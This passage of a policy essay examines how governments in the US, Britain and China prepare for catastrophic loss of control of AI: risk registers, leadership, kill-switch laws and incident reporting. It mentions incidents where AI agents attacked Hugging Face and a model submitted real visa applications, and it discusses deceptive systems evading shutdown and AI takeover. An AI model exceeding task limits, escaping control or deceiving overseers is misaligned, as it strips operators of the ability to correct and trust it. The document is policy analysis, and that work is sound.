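The government has since changed its approach to disease. The 2026 guide puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years, and prioritises planning for "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The scenario assumes half the population falls ill, but the guide says the true share could be higher or lower.

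Officials list "Disease X" on the register without knowing which pathogen will cause the next pandemic, which sets a precedent for including other ill-defined threats. The comparison is limited because pandemics have happened often enough to give officials a rough idea of their frequency, which they lack for AI catastrophes. But the register also includes a total failure of the electricity network, which the guide calls "highly unlikely", and lessons from a blackout in Spain and Portugal helped shape the 2026 assessment. Officials could learn from an attack on a foreign AI company in the same way.

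The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that officials assess how vulnerable the country is to acute risks, including how well existing precautions work, as well as how likely those risks are. This would help with AI because officials can find out today whether anyone has the authority to disconnect a rogue system, even if they don't know how likely they are to need it.

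### Countries that do prepare, and countries that overreact

Some governments prepare for very rare disasters. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch built a large system of dams and storm barriers. They required the defenses along the most densely populated stretch of coast to withstand a storm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Such a storm would score 1 for likelihood on the British scale.

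Dutch institutions help to explain this. Regional water boards manage much of the country's flood protection, hold their own elections and collect their own taxes. Their spending therefore does not compete with hospitals in the same budget, and voters can judge them on water alone. The Dutch had also lived through the terrible flood of 1953, whereas nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Their example supports Wiener's idea as well as showing a way around it, because they prepared for a worse flood than any they could remember, but only after that one.

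A shock can also make a government prepare for the wrong thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American spending on preparedness rose sharply if grants to fire departments are included, but most of those grants were meant for terrorism preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that, without the grants, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans the following year. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the federal government used for national planning in those years concerned terrorism, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

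A frightening AI incident could have a similar effect. If AI agents shut down a bank, ministers might spend heavily on protecting banks and neglect the risk that another system disrupts the water supply. They might also quickly pass a sweeping ban that they would have rejected after longer debate. Preparing before an incident gives officials time to consider which measures would help against several kinds of failure.

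Britain's response to the incidents of 2026 had not gone that far by early December. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to make the country better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, telling MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". A danger that could arise suddenly is hard to classify as purely chronic. The next edition of the register will be a simple test of whether Burnham's government has changed its planning, because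 officials could add loss of control as an acute risk and make a department responsible for it.

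## What a national leader can do that others cannot

Officials can add loss of control of AI to a risk register, but they can't make the treasury, the police and the health service rearrange their work around it. This is the starting point of the argument that preparation needs a head of government. Preparing for an AI catastrophe takes money, legal powers, information that companies keep secret and the cooperation of other countries, and no company, agency or regional government has all of these. A president or prime minister doesn't either, since legislatures make laws and approve spending, but she can ask for all of them at once and is hard to ignore.

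### American pandemic planning in 2005

In the summer of 2005, George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. He gave it to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, and told her the country needed a national strategy. Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* reports that she was already overloaded with work on counterterrorism, hurricanes and wildfires. Bush told her, "It may not happen on our watch, but the nation needs the plan."

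An influenza pandemic probably would not begin before Bush left office. Three had struck in the previous century, which suggests a chance of about 3% a year, or 9% over his remaining three years or so. The next one began in 2009, about three months after he left, and was fairly mild.

That November, in *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2005) said he had ordered every relevant department to work on the threat, and he asked Congress for $7.1 billion. He told his health secretary, Mike Leavitt, to bring state and local officials together to improve their plans. He also asked Congress to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits, because only one manufacturer in the country could still produce influenza vaccine. At the time, nobody in the world had pandemic influenza. The bird flu virus H5N1, which worried him most, had killed just over 60 people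 since late 2003.

### What the office adds

Townsend's reaction shows why somebody senior has to rank a remote risk above daily business. An adviser dealing with a hurricane has good reason to postpone preparing for a pandemic that may be thirty years away. An agency head can set different priorities only for that agency, a company only for its own staff, and a governor only for one state. A president can tell every federal department that the danger now matters, but she can't do this often, because officials soon stop listening to a leader who calls everything urgent.

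Departments also can't settle among themselves who is in charge, since each can claim the job or refuse it and none can overrule the others. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no British body has the job of working out what the whole government must be able to do in an AI crisis. They recommend choosing a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis. In their small pilot study, whose ratings they call illustrative, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated. If each of the 12 has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, there is only a 28% chance that they all work. Twelve teams could therefore each report that they were nearly ready even though the country as a whole was far from ready.

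Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. That job does not by itself give him the power to shut down a company's system.

Money is harder for a president to control. An agency can shift funds within its budget and a company can spend its own, but neither can pay for a national programme, and a president can only ask Congress to fund one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and International Responses to the Global Spread of Avian Flu* reports that Congress gave Bush $3.8 billion for pandemic influenza in a defence spending law and another $2.3 billion in an emergency one, together 86% of what he had requested. Congress had already been providing money for pandemic influenza since the 2004 budget, according to the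 Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007).

Almost no country has much law on stopping an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines forty laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again. *Preparing for AI Emergencies* (Whittaker) reports the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's finding that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

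Legislators can propose shutdown powers without their leader's support, but they may struggle to get them passed. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment proposed by the British MP Alex Sobel that would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed it. A prime minister with a majority could probably get such a power enacted within months.

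The attack on Hugging Face shows why someone may need to compel companies to disclose what they know. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. An authority with access to both companies' records might have made the connection sooner. However, compelling disclosure is the power that depends least on a national leader, because California already requires developers to report certain incidents. A national government can also use classified intelligence and cover every state. American intelligence agencies already screen some models before release, but TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) notes that companies take part voluntarily, so they could stop.

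Dealing with rival countries is a much clearer case for national leadership. The US Constitution bars US states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, and a company can't promise what its government will do. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026) describes a deadlock in which AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they can't stop because of the race with China. Only a national government can negotiate with Beijing to remove that excuse.

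Bush's example is only partly encouraging here. In September 2005 he announced a partnership whose members would share information and virus samples during an outbreak, and 88 countries had joined by November. An agreement on AI would require rivals to give up an advantage, which this partnership did not, because its members were not competing to develop viruses.

A government may also need people to believe it within hours, for example when it tells hospitals to disconnect an AI system. The company that built the system has a motive to play the problem down, and its competitors have a motive to exaggerate it. A head of government can reach everyone at once, but whether people believe her depends partly on her record. Suppose a sceptical president would raise the alarm 50% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not, while an anxious one would raise it 90% of the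 time if the danger were real and 30% if it were not. A citizen who initially puts the chance of danger at 1% should revise it to about 34% if the sceptic raises the alarm, but only to about 3% if the anxious president does. The sceptic's alarm is more convincing, but he would fail to raise it in half of the cases where the danger was real.

### The office and its holder

Shortly before Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19 shared "a failure of imagination". Experts had prepared for such events in theory, he wrote, but few had imagined terrorists flying airliners into the World Trade Center or a virus from Wuhan dragging down the world economy. He said that AI now fully engaged his own imagination, and that he would rather raise a false alarm than fall victim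 to a real danger.

The pandemic half of this argument is weak. Fourteen years before COVID-19, Bush warned publicly that a pandemic would leave hospitals short of masks, beds and syringes, and British officials had put pandemic influenza at the top of their risk register. Both governments imagined the disaster well enough, but the American effort faded and the British one rested on a wrong assumption about how the disease would spread. Even for the 2001 attacks, the official inquiry listed a failure of imagination as only one of four, along with failures of policy, capabilities and management. Imagination also doesn't help a leader choose which disaster to prepare for, since people can picture an asteroid just as vividly. The fable of the boy who cried wolf is also an odd choice, because his false alarms were why nobody came when the wolf appeared.

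Friedman is more persuasive when he quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Officials who have planned together understand the problem and trust one another, which helps them even if the crisis is not the one they expected. Any president could act on this argument, and on Friedman's proposals that the United States and China jointly defend water systems and power grids and agree on limits for their AI systems.

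Much of the column, though, is about Trump, who Friedman says often governs by social media post and has almost no regular policy process. Friedman also cites reporting by his colleagues that Trump dismisses the fear of extinction because he worries that an AI slowdown could crash the market. If Friedman is right, this president is badly suited to the task, but that doesn't show that the task needs a president. It might even be a reason not to rely on one, since preparation that depends on a president's attention will be weakest under a president who isn't interested.

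A Philadelphia Inquirer editorial, republished in The Korea Times as *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead*, combines an argument for presidential leadership on AI with criticism of Trump. It argues that a president is needed because companies driven by profit won't restrain themselves and struggle to agree on safeguards, and because someone must then bring in China. It criticizes Trump for cancelling Joe Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office and for mocking the idea of guardrails. The editorial calls him the biggest obstacle to leadership on AI, but it also says that nothing stops developers from slowing down on their own. Its model of good leadership is King Charles III, who planned to bring AI executives and government officials together. The king doesn't make policy or control a budget, so a respected figure can convene such a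 meeting without being head of government.

A commentary on the progressive news site Common Dreams is hostile to Trump but credits him with speeding up the COVID-19 vaccine, and suggests he could do the same for AI. It argues that only government has the resources and unifying force to build guardrails and get other countries to join in. DT Next's *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World’s Weirdest Men?* (2026) argues from legitimacy, comparing the present situation to a Cold War in which the chief executives of arms companies controlled the nuclear arsenal. Both are good arguments for public authority, but a legislature or an independent agency could also provide that, so neither shows that the head of government must take charge personally.

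### What outlasts a leader

Critics of personal leadership can point to what happened after 2005. The American effort was intense for about three years, and cabinet officials rehearsed their responses, but the government never completed large parts of the plan and shelved others. Tom Bossert, who worked in Bush's White House and later advised Trump on homeland security, told Good Morning America that preparation needs a yearly budget, experienced leaders and institutions that can survive any one administration. He said transferring power every four years can affect all three.

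One part that lasted was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which had its own law. Bush signed the act that set it up in December 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*. BARDA supports the development of vaccines and medicines for public health emergencies, and in 2020 it helped pay for the COVID-19 vaccines that Common Dreams credits to Trump. Townsend said officials also used parts of the old plan as a basis for their COVID-19 response.

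Other parts of Bush's plan were no help against a coronavirus. He had asked for $2.2 billion for a bird flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work only against influenza. *A Retrospective on the Avian Flu Scare of 2005*, published by the free-market institute AIER, calls the whole episode a scare and the measures "draconian". H5N1 did not cause the pandemic Bush feared, but a coronavirus later caused one, and the permanent agency and mask stockpile were useful against it. It is much harder to say how many lives they saved.

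China has made AI part of its standing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A general law on emergencies also sets out four phases of work, from prevention to reconstruction. The plan and the law give officials a framework that doesn't depend on a leader's continuing interest, although much of the technical work remains to be done.

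Policy that rests on a leader's signature is easy to reverse, as Biden's order showed. It can also become partisan. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans to investigate and oversee technology companies. If voters come to see AI safety as an anti-Trump cause, a later Republican majority may undo it for that reason alone. Bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, offer some protection.

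Defenders of leadership can reply that someone has to set institutions up. Congress created BARDA 13 months after Bush's speech, and might not have done so that soon if he had never read the book. An established agency may also keep preparing for the danger its founders had in mind even after a different one has become more urgent. A leader who wants preparation to last should therefore use her attention early in her term to get a law and a regular budget.

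### Companies and states that act first

Companies often act before a national leader does. Hugging Face stopped the July attack with its own defences, and OpenAI later withheld a model over safety concerns. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a company with duties to its shareholders can't bear the cost of restraint alone, and note that Anthropic's current safety policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI did give up revenue, but holding back one model for a few months is much easier than falling behind competitors for years.

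American states can also act, and Lau and colleagues expect that they may do so faster than Congress. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that a duty to report an incident is useful only if whoever receives the report can trace the problem, contain it and repair the damage. An emergency office in California can read a developer's report, but it has no authority over a data centre in Virginia.

Federal action could even weaken what the states have done. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping more protective state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would let national leadership add to the states' work.

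### Emergency powers against a remote threat

A government that can switch off AI systems can also threaten to switch off a critic's system or demand favours from AI companies. Yann LeCun, whom TVW quotes, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people receive. People who worry far more than he does about misalignment share some of this fear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers, along with a takeover by AI itself.

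The risk of abuse is especially serious when the threat is unlikely. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a real loss of control that requires a shutdown, and a 1 in 20 chance that a leader invents or exaggerates one. Ten out of eleven uses of the power to order a shutdown would then be abuses. The power might still be worth having, since one genuine use could prevent far more harm than ten abuses cause, but legislators should design it mainly with misuse in mind.

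In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company, on national security grounds, to bar all foreign nationals from it and from a less restricted version. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it had blocked a known method of bypassing the safeguards. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The order may have been a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't judge this without the evidence.

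The usual reply to the fear of abuse is to define the powers in advance. Perez argues that the law should specify who can order a stop, what evidence justifies it, who reviews it and when the system can run again. The AI Kill Switch Act would settle some of these questions. It would give the power to order a stop to the Department of Homeland Security, not the president, and would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before giving an order. But those officials all work for the same president, so they are a weaker check than a court or a vote in Congress.

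Narrow definitions also have a drawback. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

Time limits are another safeguard, but they work only if someone other than the leader has to approve an extension. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and within about a week if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers can use the act only when an emergency has happened or is about to, so they cannot use it against a distant threat. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner only with a resolution that the president can veto. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four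 decades. Other politicians gain none of these powers by calling something a national emergency. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that the senator used the term in a speech calling on Congress to act.

Review also takes time, which an AI crisis may not allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical Cuban Missile Crisis that runs ten times as fast and lasts 31 hours. It quotes Robert Kennedy, who believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course. A legislature might be too slow for such a crisis, but a president acting alone might choose badly. One compromise is to let the executive act immediately under conditions legislators have already approved, then have a court or the legislature review the order within days. In the example above, if review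 quickly overturned nine in ten abuses and never blocked a genuine use, the share of standing orders that were abuses would fall from ten in eleven to half.

None of this guarantees that a shutdown order would work. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. In *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, the environmental campaigner David Kyler (2026) doubts that shutdown laws could control systems that are able to deceive people. If they are right, a shutdown power might fail against a rogue AI system but still work against a law-abiding company, which makes the limits on that power more important.

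## How American, British and Chinese leaders have treated the risk

Donald Trump has written that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Andy Burnham has told Parliament that AI could advance faster than people can control it. Their governments' actions differ much less than their words. In early December 2026, both still relied mainly on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. Chinese leaders discuss catastrophe less openly, but Chinese officials have included the risk of losing control of AI in their guidance. They also regulate AI services more tightly than the American and British governments do, though mostly for other reasons.

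### From Bletchley to Paris

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That October his officials wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. According to City AM's *No10*, experts in the Government Office for Science still thought such a threat "highly unlikely", because an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it and avoid being switched off.

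Sunak then held a summit at Bletchley Park in November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also announced a government institute to test such models. Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

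The consensus did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a second order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had made under Biden's. At a summit in Paris that February, China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. A few days later the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said, "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists." He said the institute would not rule on bias or free speech, but he kept chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the undermining of human control on its research list.

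### What the leaders say about catastrophe

Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). The Associated Press reports that he posted in September 2026 that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one "in spades".

A president can give orders within hours and a legislature can't, but he can act only on what he knows. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody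 had compromised its systems. The president could not have prevented the August applications unless somebody had noticed those in May and told him. A strong president therefore needs at least one other guardrail, a reliable way of hearing about incidents.

Trump's officials seem to accept this. In June 2026 he signed a directive on AI in the security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires AI systems in use to be "robust, steerable, controllable" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy in October, accepts that there are risks but ranks falling behind above the others. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), adding that the leading country could deal with the other risks better.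 The administration's working position is therefore that control matters but losing to China matters more, which is easier to defend than calling the danger a hoax.

Burnham gave his warning on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out the conclusion of a letter he had asked AISI to publish that afternoon. The institute was "highly uncertain", but believed that AI could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it if development continued as it was. It also judged that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also told MPs that it was not "all doom".

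The Associated Press lost some of the institute's caution by describing it as "not certain" rather than "highly uncertain". The institute gave no probability and concluded only that a loss of control "could" happen, so people who put the chance at 3% and at 60% could both sign the letter. The letter also concerns "significant consequences for harm", not extinction. It is a reasonable basis for preparing, but a minister who quoted it as a forecast of disaster would be overstating it.

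The evidence behind it is stronger on capabilities than on control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Nobody has a comparable measure of how fast oversight is improving, which would be needed to tell whether it is falling behind.

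Burnham linked the warning to a cyberattack that had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers, but he said they had used AI tools. If the tools did what criminals told them to do, the attack was misuse rather than a loss of control. Burnham also told MPs that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Officials looking harder for signs of AI may explain part of that rise.

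His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had sounded more sceptical in September. He told Ahmed that he worried about models going beyond what people had asked, but that it took severe "logical loops" to turn this into an existential question. He and Burnham can both be right, because a loss of control could do enormous damage without killing everyone.

In public, Xi Jinping usually mentions the dangers of AI along with its benefits. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". His government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 had already called for AI to remain under human control.

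Chinese technical guidance is more specific. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the danger that future AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is closer to what worries Anthropic's researchers than anything Trump has said. But in Chinese policy, "controllable" can describe a chatbot that never criticises the Communist Party as well as a system that obeys its operators. A company could train a model never to criticise the Party without making it any safer in the sense of obeying its operators.

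### Who is in charge

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Clayton chairs the group. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

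Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarised press reports of the group's charter, which the White House had not yet released in full. According to those reports, the group must examine AI risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. Its report to Trump should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The members formally adopted the charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They have 120 days from that date to deliver the report, so it is due around 12 February 2027.

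At that first meeting the members divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director took responsibility for the accord that Trump had signed with AI companies in September, and Michael for designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). They also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". That last topic is the closest the group has come to addressing misalignment. According to the White House, new laws were not on the agenda.

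This gives the United States a named official to ask about AI-enabled threats, which it lacked before. But all four leaders already have demanding jobs, and the group's main task so far is to write recommendations. If an AI agent escaped in January, it would still be unclear who could order a company to shut the agent down.

Burnham reorganised his government before the public had heard much about rogue agents. On 20 July he made Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Four days later he appointed the former science minister Patrick Vallance to chair an AI taskforce that reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce also took responsibility for AISI, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). In November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

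A committee under the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, which no junior minister can do. But the science department no longer exists after the reorganisation. Ministers had told Parliament in February that the department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. Emergency planners now need to know which office keeps the register and whether anyone still updates it.

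Both governments have given the same people the job of promoting AI and the job of guarding against it. The first task Trump gave his group was to keep America in the lead. Vallance's taskforce must get public services to use more AI, which Tech Show London, an events company, calls "the metric government is judged on". Combining the jobs has advantages, since officials who understand how hospitals use AI will know what a shutdown would break. But an official who wants to delay a system must go against a target set by her own boss. Tony Blair's institute, however, warns in The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026) that governments will fall behind if they think only about the risks.

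China spreads the work on AI risk across several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, while the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues the national emergency plan. Several universities and research institutes have formed a network that represents China abroad as its counterpart to AISI. The Communist Party leadership is above them all and can make AI a priority for every ministry at once.

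### What is binding and what is only promised

It is easy to mistake an announcement for a measure that already works. The table separates the two for early December 2026.

| Country | In force | Voluntary, planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | State laws such as California's; no general federal duty to report AI incidents | The White House accord; early government access to new models; a federal reporting system; several bills in Congress |
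| Britain | General laws on computers and data; no special duties for developers of the most advanced models | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill; testing by AISI; new international standards |
| China | Security assessment and registration for many public AI services; AI incidents in the national emergency plan | The *AI Safety Governance Framework* |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page, signed by Trump and by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the results. The accord covers misalignment, since the companies agree to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their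 models and to ensure that the models do not hack systems "in unintended ways". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that it is not enforceable in court.

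On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and agreed some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor its models' alignment.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
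- Also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates are useful because outsiders can check some of them. On 1 January a reporter can ask Meta who its auditor is. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, the audit results go to its own directors, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them or send them to the government. A company that ignored the accord would break no law, although one that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor might have to answer to Ferguson's FTC, which polices deceptive claims.

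Incident reporting may become mandatory sooner. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said developers must report such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but did not name a legal penalty. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said officials were considering mandatory reporting and told an interviewer that Americans want "the government [to be] the cop on the beat". He also rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI for acting alone, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

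The day after the task force's first meeting, three federal agencies published ten recommended practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their new term, "SI control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and, in doing so, breaks its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The term excludes cases where a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, because somebody did instruct it. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. The agencies also want companies to look at near misses.

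California law requires companies to report AI incidents, but it covers fewer of them than the agencies' definition, which no company has to follow. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known case so far, did not meet California's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. A federal rule that made the agencies' definition binding would do more than either that definition or California's law does now.

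Early access to new models is voluntary too. Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order (Federal Register, 2026) makes it American policy to improve security "by working collaboratively with the private sector". But the same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by barring foreigners from using them. The administration is evidently willing to compel a company when it sees a threat, but it has not told companies in advance what would make it do so.

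Britain's Labour Party pledged in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a 2025 opinion article in LabourList, blames competing priorities. Burnham's statement of 30 November does not mention a bill. After the Hugging Face attack, a letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

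He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This would help with some misaligned systems, because a water company attacked by an AI agent would have to report it quickly. But the duty falls on the victim, so the developer of an escaped agent would have to report only if it were a covered business and the attack had hit its own systems. The bill as it stood also left out government services such as the Department for Work and Pensions, and ministers offered only an amendment committing them to review this.

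AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* recounts a Financial Times report in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true, because AISI sees only the models that companies choose to share. Stuart Harvey, a software executive, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there. That would give AISI some leverage if companies valued the British market enough to comply.

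China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The official standard for testing them lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as text that undermines state power or discriminates against a group. These rules might not cover an agent that broke out of a laboratory before its public release. Cybersecurity measures in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report a serious incident, but, as in the British bill, the duty falls mainly on the operators of the affected systems.

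China's national emergency plan also covers AI incidents, but the published documents do not show whether any provincial official has practised cutting off a rogue system or could do it. It is also unclear whether British or American officials have practised this or could do it.

### What a Democratic Congress could change

The election gave Democrats control of both houses of the Congress that meets on 3 January 2027, but that alone does not give them the power to regulate AI. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Bills that the old Congress has not passed, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

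It does give them the committees, whose chairs can summon AI executives, demand documents, and ask Clayton in public who would stop a runaway system and under which law. They can also write spending bills, which Trump needs to keep the government running, and could use one to fund AI testing. Two House Democrats have already criticised the task force. Lori Trahan told CNN it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubted it would produce concrete protections.

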